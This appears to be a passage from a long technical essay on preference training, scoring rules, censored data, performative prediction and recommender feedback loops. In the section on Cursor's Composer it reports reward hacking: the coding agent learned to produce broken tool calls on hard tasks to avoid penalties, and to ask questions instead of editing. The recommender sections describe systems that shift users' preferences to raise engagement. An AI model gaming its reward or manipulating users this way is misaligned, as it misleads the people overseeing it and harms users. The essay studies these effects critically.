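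The paper gives two accounts of where these pairs come from. In the main text, JD.com's analysts build small forecasting models for products they know well, and the team takes the pairs from those models because it believes the models reflect the analysts' experience and preferences. In the appendix, business experts in areas such as books and electronics make the forecasts. The team pairs each expert's forecast with the large model's and labels the one with the smaller error as the good one. This produced 4,532 pairs, including 1,711 for food and lifestyle products but only 47 for fashion.

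According to the appendix, the "preference" is an accuracy label. The expert supplies a candidate, but whether it is labelled as preferred depends on the sales figures. *Expert-Guided Forecast Editing for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses the word "expert" even more loosely, for a program that compares two forecasts and has access to the future values.

Training on pairs can help even when the sales figures are known, because an expert's forecast can filter out some of the noise in sales. Suppose the model forecast 100 kettles, the expert forecast 120 and the shop sold 150. The pair teaches the model only that 120 was better than 100, while the sales record gives the actual figure. But if 30 of those kettles went to one hotel that happened to be refurbishing, nobody could have predicted those sales, and 120 is the better target. The filter is imperfect, because the expert's forecast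 is sometimes better only by luck.

### A bell curve around a single number

Methods such as GRPO compare an output's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. But TimeHF's network outputs one number for each day and no probabilities, so Qi and colleagues treat each forecast as the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1. If the old policy forecasts 100 and the new one 100.5, a forecast of 101 is about 1.45 times as likely under the new policy.

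Every product gets the same variance, so the curve doesn't reflect how uncertain each product's sales are. The formula as printed also makes the ratio always 1, because it evaluates each policy's curve at that policy's own forecast, where all such curves have the same height. If the code follows the formula, training can only work through the reward.

That reward has an odd property. Let $s$ be the model's original forecast, $c$ the chosen forecast and $f$ the new forecast that training is adjusting. The reward is the log of the height, at $f$, of a bell curve centred on $c$. From this the method subtracts a baseline, which is the log height at $f$ of a curve centred on the rejected forecast, and a KL penalty for leaving $s$. Qi and colleagues treat the original forecast as the rejected one. With variances of 1, and apart from constants, the total is

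$$A(f) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(f-c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f-s)^2 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}(f-s)^2$$

Its slope is $(c-s) - \beta(f-s)$, which is zero at

$$f^* = s + \frac{c-s}{\beta}$$

With $s = 100$, $c = 120$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at 140, well beyond the expert's forecast. $A$ is 100 at a forecast of 120, 200 at 140 and 100 again at 160. A smaller $\beta$ moves the peak further away, and the peak is at the expert's forecast only when $\beta = 1$.

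The baseline causes the overshoot. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a baseline does not depend on the output being scored, so subtracting it leaves the best output unchanged. Here the baseline depends on $f$, so the model is rewarded for moving away from its old forecast in the expert's direction. Without the baseline, the peak would be at 113.

Under the appendix's labelling rule, if the model's own forecast of 100 was closer to actual sales than the expert's 120, then 100 is the chosen forecast and 120 the rejected one. The same calculation then puts the peak at 60, even though 100 was the more accurate forecast.

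TPO also includes two squared-error terms, which change these results considerably. One measures the new forecast's distance from the chosen forecast, and the other measures its distance from the rejected one. The team got the best results with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. If both terms count as penalties, with an overall weight of 1, the peak falls from 140 to about 121 in the first example and rises from 60 to about 95 in the second. Without these terms, accuracy was still better than before preference training, so the model evidently did not move to a distant peak.

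### How much did the pairs contribute?

JD.com's offline tests covered more than 30,000 products and measured the relative improvement in accuracy over the company's earlier system. On this measure, a 14.77 percent improvement would raise an accuracy of 60 percent to about 69 percent.

| Version of TimeHF | Improvement over the earlier system |
|---|---|
| 300 million parameters, first stage only | 9.47% |
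| With supervised training | 10.98% |
| With supervised training and DPO | 11.15% |
| With supervised training and TPO, without squared-error terms | 12.34% |
| With supervised training and full TPO | 14.77% |
| 6 billion parameters, first stage only | 10.68% |

Full TPO added 3.79 points, about three times as much as making the model twenty times larger did. But 2.43 of those points depend on the squared-error terms, which mostly train the model to copy the better forecast. The rest of TPO added 1.36 points, and DPO on the same pairs added only 0.17. So the pairs seem to have helped mainly as examples to imitate. Qi and colleagues did not report the most informative comparison, which would be with a model trained for the same number of steps on the actual sales of the products in the pairs.

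TPO raised the gain from 9.46 to 29.51 percent for products that rarely sell, but only from 17.99 to 20.08 percent for bestsellers. This fits the idea that experts filter out noise, because a product with few sales has an especially noisy record.

JD.com reports that the model improved on its previous forecasting system by 33.21 percent in live use. The company does not say how much of this came from preference training, and the best overall improvement in the offline tests was less than half as large. In a later comparison at JD.com, the same model outperformed the company's original deep learning system by 12 to 14 percent.

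### Why the closer forecast can be the worse one

Ranking forecasts by their distance from what happened looks like a safe way to make preference pairs. For probabilities, it rewards overconfidence.

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 is closer to the outcome of 1. If it doesn't, 0.7 is closer to 0. The overconfident forecast therefore wins 70 percent of the pairs. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. On average the two forecasts score

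$$0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25 \quad\text{for } 0.9, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21 \quad\text{for } 0.7$$

The pairs record which forecast scored better but not by how much, the same flaw that favoured the usually faster route through the centre. Compared with 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 improves the Brier score by 0.08 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.32 when it does not. A forecast of 1 would beat 0.9 in 70 percent of pairs, even though its average Brier score is worse, at 0.30. More data would not fix this. If the reference model gives 0.7 and 0.9 equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, a model trained with DPO on unlimited pairs of the two would give 0.9 more than 99.9 percent of the time.

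Sales forecasts have a similar problem. Suppose a product sells nothing on 60 percent of days and five units on the others, for an average of two a day. A forecast of zero is closer to actual sales than a forecast of two on most days, so it is preferred in most pairs. But a shop that followed it would never stock the product.

Researchers studying human forecasters knew about this effect long before DPO. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should usually exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one. Witkowski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that single-prize contests encourage people to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. A preference pair is a contest of this kind between two forecasts.

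### Language models trained on outcomes

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained two language models on pairs of their own forecasts. Each model wrote two forecasts, with reasoning, for each of 9,427 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The researchers labeled the forecast closer to the outcome as the chosen one for DPO. As a control, they trained copies of the models on the same forecasts with random labels.

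On 2,300 later questions, Phi-4's average Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.200, compared with 0.214 for its control. The score of the other model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 0.212 to 0.197, and its control did not improve. The models therefore learned something from the outcome labels beyond what they could pick up from the news summaries in the prompts.

Contrary to what the example might suggest, training on rankings did not make these forecasts worse on average, probably because the original models had been too cautious. But the distribution of scores changed as expected from the example. For the DeepSeek model, forecasts that gave the actual outcome at least a 78 percent chance rose from 23 to 33 percent of the total. Bad misses, which gave it less than a 30 percent chance, rose from 7.5 to 8.5 percent. The reported results do not include *calibration*, which is how closely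 the forecasts match observed frequencies. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 80 percent of the events given an 80 percent chance happen.

Three months later, much the same team switched to reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports that standard GRPO made the model badly overconfident. The model put 39.3 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it called this extremely unlikely and gave a probability of 0.

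The cause is a step in GRPO that divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two forecasts, this always gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference between them, so GRPO turns the scores back into a ranking. If the forecasts are 0.7 and 0.9 and the event has a 70 percent chance, the average advantage of 0.9 is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and training favours it. Without the division, the average is $0.7 \times 0.04 - 0.3 \times 0.16 = -0.02$, and training favours 0.7. Larger groups keep more information about the size of errors, but the division still shrinks the rare, large misses relative to the frequent small gains. When the researchers removed it, only 7.9 percent of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges.

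The remaining difficulty is that the model sees each event happen only once. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes for long enough can still drift towards forecasts of 0 and 100 percent, and suggests stopping training early. To avoid a similar problem, Turtel's team showed the model each question only once; on a second pass it would have begun to memorise the answers.

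Later experiments left out the division. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model with the logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened, which punishes confident mistakes severely. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on the same model and data. All five are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its true belief. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Scores are comparable only within a test set.

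| Test set and reward | Brier score, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,265 Polymarket questions, Brier reward, GRPO without the division | 0.215 → 0.192 | 0.089 → 0.054 |
| 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, log reward | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| 965 questions about news events, log reward | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |
| The same 965 questions, Brier reward | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |
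| The same 965 questions, reward concentrated on forecasts near 0.5 | 0.186 → 0.173 | 0.110 → 0.095 |

The market's own prices still did better on the Polymarket questions, with a Brier score of 0.151 and a calibration error of 0.043. All of these tests used events that had already happened, with later news hidden from the model, and nobody acted on the forecasts. The comparison of rewards mostly relies on one training run per reward.

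The 2026 comparison also omitted the KL penalty, which usually guards against a flawed reward. A proper scoring rule already gives the true probability the best expected score, so the penalty would only reduce accuracy by keeping forecasts close to those of the less accurate original model. The log reward produced the least noise in the forecasts, which the researchers consider valuable when someone acts on each forecast separately. Replenishment is such a case, because an unlucky forecast leads to an order before anyone can average it with others.

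Preference pairs may be more useful for the parts of a forecast that no scoring rule covers. In *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory* (2026), a language model that has been shown what the market did compares two pieces of advice on their reasoning, suggestions, handling of risk and predicted direction. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these choices with DPO outperformed its 235-billion-parameter teacher on both prediction and quality of advice. Because the judging model has seen the outcome, it may rate an argument as sound when the prediction was right only by luck.

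### Comparing outcomes instead of forecasts

A judge can also compare two possible outcomes and say which is closer to what happened. Suppose a wholesale customer orders either no crates or ten, with equal probability, and after each order the judge compares "none", "five" and "ten" in pairs. "Five" beats "none" whenever the customer orders ten, and it beats "ten" whenever the customer orders nothing. Each possibility therefore wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so all three get equal Bradley-Terry weights. Reading those weights as probabilities gives a one-third chance to an order of five, which never happens.

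*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same error in a simulation. A robot arm pushes a small cube past an object it must not touch, and a language model predicts the probabilities of twelve outcomes. The researchers simulated each push under 80 combinations of hidden conditions, such as friction and delay, to find the true probabilities. They trained the model until its predictions closely matched these probabilities, then trained it further on truthful comparisons. The further training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that had occurred in none of the 80 runs.

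More comparisons did not correct this, because the distorted probabilities minimize the Bradley-Terry loss. Training on the same comparisons did not produce the shift when the loss accounted for how the judge made its choices. Shi and colleagues used a simple version of the DPO loss without a real reference model, so ordinary DPO might behave somewhat differently.

The distortion affected decisions when the robot compared the probability of an accident with a fixed limit. It wrongly refused about 13 percent of pushes, up from 1.7 percent. Excluding four physically impossible outcomes made this increase much smaller, and adjusting the limit largely eliminated it. But adjusting the limit requires the true probabilities, which the preference comparisons were supposed to replace.

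### What the forecast says and what the order should be

An expert may keep choosing the higher of two sales forecasts because running out of stock is worse than having some left over, not because they expect high sales. Operations researchers separate these two reasons with the *newsvendor rule*, named after a seller who has to decide how many newspapers to buy each morning.

Suppose a lost sale costs 4 and an unsold unit costs 1. One more unit saves 4 if a customer wants it and wastes 1 otherwise, so it is worth stocking until the chance that demand is already covered reaches

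$$\frac{4}{4+1} = 80\%$$

The shop should stock the 80th percentile of its demand forecast. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, that is about 117 units. The dispatcher's threshold for taking a detour came from the same kind of calculation.

An expert who prefers 117 to 100 might therefore be giving the right order quantity but the wrong forecast. If a model learns 117 as its forecast, a program that then applies the newsvendor rule will count the cost of empty shelves twice and order about 134 units. The error also persists when costs change, so if the supplier starts taking back unsold stock, the company has to retrain the model. With the rule kept separate from the forecast, it would only have to change one number.

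This is why it matters which account of the labeling in TimeHF is right. Labels based on forecast error mostly exclude the expert's view of costs, since a deliberately high forecast is preferred only when sales turn out high. If the labels reflect analysts' preferences, as the main text suggests, the analysts' view of costs could influence the forecast unnoticed. TimeHF's fixed variance doesn't help, because it cannot provide a meaningful 80th percentile for any product.

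Companies can instead put the cost into the training of the ordering decision. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a reinforcement learning policy that decides the orders for every product Alibaba sells on its shopping platform Tmall. They found the newsvendor costs impractical to use because nobody can say exactly what a lost sale costs, and sales records don't show how many customers left because a product was out of stock. The reward therefore combines the share of days that end out of stock with the average time a unit stays in the warehouse. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), reducing the share of out-of-stock days by one percentage point counts as much as reducing the average warehouse time by about two days. That exchange rate is a preference, and a manager who disagrees can change it without labelling any pairs.

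JD.com has also trained a model to make the ordering decision itself. In *ORPR*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculate good orders from past sales, using an optimization model with explicit penalties for stockouts and stored goods. A neural network learns to imitate these orders and is then refined by reinforcement learning, with expert guidance for special situations such as promotions. A month-long live test in September 2025 covered 331 products and 3,899 product-warehouse combinations. The cost of holding stock was about 30 percent lower than with JD.com's existing method, products were in stock 2.29 percent more often, and goods spent 5.27 fewer days in storage. Both availability and storage improved, so the result does not depend on how the company weighs one against the other. The test does not show how much the reinforcement learning stage contributed.

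### Business knowledge without preference pairs

The next version of JD.com's forecasting model appears to have dropped preference pairs. In *TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), every forecasting loss compares the model's predictions with recorded sales, either day by day or over a planning period, and the training method does not use chosen and rejected forecasts. A preference stage could remain only in the language model that reads the planners' notes. JD.com trained that language model further for retail tasks, including forecasting, but does not explain how.

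In TimeHF 2.0, experts write down what they know. A planner might write that a promotion will begin in nine days, with some advertising beforehand, and that demand should ease afterwards. The language model turns the note into numbers, and the forecasting model combines them with the product's sales history. Training on sales then teaches the model how much weight to give such notes. If planners routinely exaggerate demand to avoid empty shelves, the model can learn to correct for this, whereas a model trained to prefer their forecasts would learn to exaggerate too.

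A note also reaches the model before the event. An error-based preference pair can be labelled only after the sales are known, which is too late to improve the forecast for next week's promotion.

JD.com ran the new model alongside its production system on 200,000 products from January to September 2026. Both versions of TimeHF were compared with the company's original deep learning system.

| Improvement in daily accuracy | National forecasts | Forecasts for local distribution centres |
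|---|---|---|
| First TimeHF | 13.84% | 12.02% |
| TimeHF 2.0 | 18.25% | 19.44% |
| TimeHF 2.0 without written knowledge | Not reported | 18.02% |

Written knowledge added 1.42 points to the local forecasts, information from other regions added 1.56, and structured data, such as promotion schedules and weather forecasts, added 2.10. The old and new models differ in too many ways to tell whether dropping the preference stage helped or hurt. But JD.com did improve on its preference-trained model without reporting any use of new preference pairs.

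TimeHF 2.0 also predicts a probability for each range of daily sales, which is closer to what the newsvendor rule requires. A planner could read off an 80th percentile for Tuesday. But most orders must last several days, and Han and colleagues caution that planners cannot simply add up daily percentiles. If sales on different days vary independently, high and low days partly cancel out, so adding seven daily 80th percentiles would give too much stock for the week.

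## What happens when decisions change the feedback they are judged by?

When a shop orders stock based on a forecast, the forecast also limits how much the shop can sell. If customers want 150 punnets of strawberries but the shop has stocked only 100, it records 100 sales. A model trained on those sales will underestimate demand, so the shop will order too little next time. Clicks and patient outcomes have a similar weakness as training data when the model's own decisions helped produce them.

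### Sales that nobody recorded

Statisticians call such sales data *censored*, because they show only the smaller of demand and stock. Suppose daily demand is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200 punnets, and the shop always sets its stock to match its average recorded sales. If it starts with 150, it sells 137.5 a day on average, so it cuts its stock to about 138, then to 130, then to 126. Stock keeps falling towards 100, although average demand is still 150. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) calls this a spiral-down effect. In its simulation, a forecast that allowed for stockouts reduced lost sales even though the shop spent less on stock.

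The newsvendor rule can instead keep a shop stuck at the wrong stock level. With the same costs as before, 4 for a lost sale and 1 for an unsold unit, the shop should stock the 80th percentile of demand, which is 180. But a shop that stocks 150 sells out on half of its days, so the 80th percentile of its recorded sales is 150, and the shop orders 150 again. This costs it 62.5 a day on average, compared with 40 if it stocked 180, and it can't detect the mistake by collecting more sales records.

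Hourly records from 898 stores in China, published in *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), show how common the problem is. Stockout rates were usually below 2 percent after the 6 a.m. delivery but reached 26 percent by 8 p.m. The team estimated the missing demand and trained forecasting models on the completed records, which cut the average underestimate from 7.37 percent to nearly zero. Nobody can observe demand for a product that has run out, so the team tested its estimates by hiding sales from hours when products were in stock, though those hours may have been less busy than the ones in which products ran out. Where forecasts lead to orders automatically, as at JD.com, the system itself has to make this correction because no planner is there to notice the empty shelf.

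### Failures that received no score

The company Cursor trains Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands in a user's software project, on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In a live A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

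At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If a valid attempt at a hard task succeeds 20 percent of the time and scores +1 for success and −1 for failure, its average score is −0.6, whereas a broken call receives no score. Penalties for failed valid attempts can shift probability to broken calls, making them more common even though training never rewards them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad examples.

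Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise Composer for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never favoured editing over asking, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulator, because people who need working code will object. Their objections help only if they reach the engineers. The first fault removed failures from the training data, and the team found the second by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Feedback on Cursor's autocomplete model is also incomplete, for a more ordinary reason. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model shows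 a suggestion only when its confidence is high enough, so users never accept or reject the others.

### Changing the viewer

A recommender can increase engagement by finding videos that people like or by changing what they like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied the second possibility with simulated users. Drawing on an economic theory, they assumed that users gradually adopt preferences that the recommender's selection makes easier to satisfy. The simulation also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes.

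The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and used reinforcement learning to train another to maximise it over a series of choices. They then scored the chosen items by three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if they had seen random selections.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random selections |
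|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole series | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole series, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on engagement, the only measure a platform would normally see, and worst on the other two. The penalised version was trained to score well on all three measures, so its better totals partly reflect that training. It also lost 30 percent of the engagement, a reduction Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the simulation shows that the incentive can exist but not how strong it is on a real platform.

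### Which preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a general form. A person's state of mind, $\theta$, includes anything that affects how they judge an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the situation $s$ and $\theta$, so the same step may be good by one state of mind and bad by another. A recommender trained on long-term engagement roughly maximises

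$$R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(s_2, a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_H, a_H)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $R_{\theta_t}$ is the reward according to the person's state of mind at step $t$.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects to the first exposure and scores it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later exposure +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, exposing him at every step totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Any system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him. Bob would never have wanted this before he was converted, but afterwards he wants it to continue.

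Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences to serve.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | It rewards converting Bob |
| Final | The person at the end | Bob's original objection counts for nothing, so even one step is enough to justify converting him |
| Initial | The person at the start | It can lock in preferences that the person would have outgrown |
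| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping them develop any further |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | It may allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
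| Unambiguous improvement | Every version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change the person for the worse, though it may seem the safest choice. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it.

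Looking only one step ahead rules out slow manipulation, but it also misses delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks at first but loses viewers' trust over time, and YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid it. Kuaishou's P-Score, which rates one video at a time, comes closest to the myopic rule. The eight rules conflict because Bob favors opposite actions in his two states of mind, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one is the real Bob. If the system had taught him to enjoy vegetables, the numbers could be the same, but most people would side with the later Bob.

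### Do real recommenders change people?

The strongest evidence from a live platform comes from a 2023 experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current political news in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on party identification or on hostility between the parties.

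Turning the algorithm off did not reverse the change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them in the chronological feed. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effect from switching off the algorithm, but Gauthier and colleagues show why that result cannot rule out an effect from the original exposure. A platform that tests its recommender by turning it off for long-time users could miss a lasting influence for the same reason.

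Other experiments have found little or no effect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and varied how one-sided its recommendations were. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, this had limited effects on political attitudes. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), found that recommendations did change which videos people chose. It also cautioned that the design could not detect the effects of long exposure or effects on especially susceptible groups.

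Evidence on tastes outside politics is also mixed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cites research in which recommendations led individuals to explore more widely but concentrated overall demand on fewer items, and other research in which they reduced the variety of people's listening over time. None of this research tests the claim behind the simulation, that a system trained for long-term engagement will move people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

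### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that result when the bank uses a model with parameters $\theta$ (which here describe the model, not a state of mind), and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's error on a case $z$. The *performative risk* is the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

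$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has lower error on the data this model produced. Retraining a stable model on its own data therefore leaves it unchanged.

The two can differ, as in this example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin. Suppose 70 percent of a risky group of applicants would default if the bank predicted 50 percent, and each ten-point increase in the prediction raises the default rate by two points. If the bank predicts 70 percent, 74 percent default. If it then retrains and predicts 74 percent, 74.8 percent default. The process settles at 75 percent, where prediction and outcome agree. If an equally large safe group is the mirror image, with a stable prediction of 25 percent, the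 average Brier score at these stable predictions is 0.1875.

The optimal model exaggerates the risk: it predicts that 83.3 percent of the risky group will default, and 76.7 percent do. Its Brier score, 0.1833, is still slightly better than the stable model's, because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict. The model is optimal only in prediction error, and an applicant in the risky group is better off under the stable model.

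Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. A company that retrains until its model stops changing has therefore not shown that the model is good, and the shop that keeps ordering 150 punnets is in a similar position.

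### Accurate predictions that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. The hospital withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the worst predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

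Suppose 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours and 70 percent of those with slow-growing tumours survive six months with treatment. A new policy then withholds treatment from the fast-growing group, and its survival rate falls to 20 percent. Hospitals often judge such models by the *AUC*, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the groups are the same size, the AUC rises from 0.65 before the policy to 0.75 after it. The model appears to have improved because the patients it gave a poor prognosis now die more often without treatment.

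A calibration check would show a change, since the model predicted 40 percent survival and only 20 percent survived. It would not show whether the change was harmful, because a model that directed treatment to the right patients would also make its old predictions wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. If the hospital then retrains the model, the new version will correctly predict 20 percent survival and seem to justify withholding treatment.

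The proofs cover a simple setting with two groups, in which doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. In numerical experiments, the team also found harmful models with a rising AUC when treatment effects were of ordinary size. Doctors already use predictions in this way. For example, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

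### What random exploration can repair

*Exploration* means sometimes taking an action that the current policy would not choose, in order to learn what happens. It works well for censored sales, because a shop that always stocks 150 punnets cannot measure demand above 150, while a single day with 200 can reveal some of it. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculated the most a shop could lose by relying on past sales instead of knowing the true pattern of demand. With 50 past observations, replacing one ordinary day with a day of deliberately high stock reduced this loss by about 23.5 percent, and replacing five reduced it by about 61 percent. Without such days, a standard statistical correction for stockouts stopped improving after a few dozen observations.

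Exploration can also uncover tastes that a recommender has neglected. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a live experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week in 2022, the platform promoted short clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. Each user in the treatment group received at most one promoted clip, yet late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent. Use remained higher for weeks after the campaign.

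Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The clips produced the missing feedback, and the system then recommended more celebrity content. The experiment randomised the promotion rather than the system's learning, so this explanation rests on how feeds and viewing changed afterwards. The researchers describe the result as a better match between users and content, but the campaign was supposed to help people sleep, and the system had found more content that kept them awake. Similarly, showing Bob a random conspiracy video would reveal how he reacts to it, but not which version of Bob the system should serve.

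For performative predictions, what gets randomised also matters. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform once deployed. A bank that gives a few random applicants a lower rate can learn how the rate affects them, but not how applicants would behave if they all knew that the rules had changed.

Randomising individual decisions can also be too dangerous, as it would be for a car on a public road. For medical predictions, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives the model to some caregivers, chosen at random, and not to others, then compares their patients' outcomes. Such a trial could expose the harm in the radiotherapy example because it measures survival instead of prediction accuracy. The hospital would still have to decide how much extra survival justifies the side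 effects.

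## With whom is a decision-making model aligned?

A trial can show how many patients survive under a new model, but not whose idea of a good outcome the model should serve. Engineers often skip this question by calling a system "aligned", a word with at least four meanings when a model's outputs are operational decisions:

- The output scores well on the operator's objective.
- It matches what the user chooses.
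- It serves what the user would endorse on reflection.
- It respects the claims of everyone the decision affects.

Kuaishou used the word in the first sense when it called OneRec's training on reward-model scores "preference alignment".

The aligned action can be different under each of the four senses. Suppose a delivery platform has to assign a courier to a hot meal at 9 p.m. The customer has requested the fastest courier for an extra €2, which the platform charges only if it sends that courier. All four available couriers have been logged in since 5 p.m., and the platform pays them per delivery.

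| Courier | Arrives after | Net cost to the platform | Deliveries so far tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who is already carrying another order | 40 minutes | €3 | 9 |
| Ben, on a moped | 18 minutes | €4, after the customer's €2 | 10 |
| Chloe, on a bicycle | 25 minutes | €5 | 9 |
| Dev, on a bicycle | 29 minutes | €5 | 1 |

A platform that minimises its costs sends Ana. The customer has chosen Ben, but if she looked through a month of these charges, she might decide that saving seven minutes is not worth €2 and prefer Chloe. Dev has earned almost nothing all evening, and sending him instead of Chloe makes the customer wait only four minutes longer, so a platform that gives weight to the couriers' claims might send him.

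A broader business objective could change the first answer. If slow deliveries drive customers away, for example, the platform may do better by sending Ben. Even then, its data would favour some senses over others. The platform records costs and button presses automatically, but it has to ask customers what they regret, and it learns what Dev is owed only if someone decides that couriers' earnings matter.

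### Choosing values for a recommender

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, want recommendations to serve users, designers and society as a whole. Society includes people who never use the system, such as residents of a quiet neighbourhood that fills with traffic because an app routes drivers through it.

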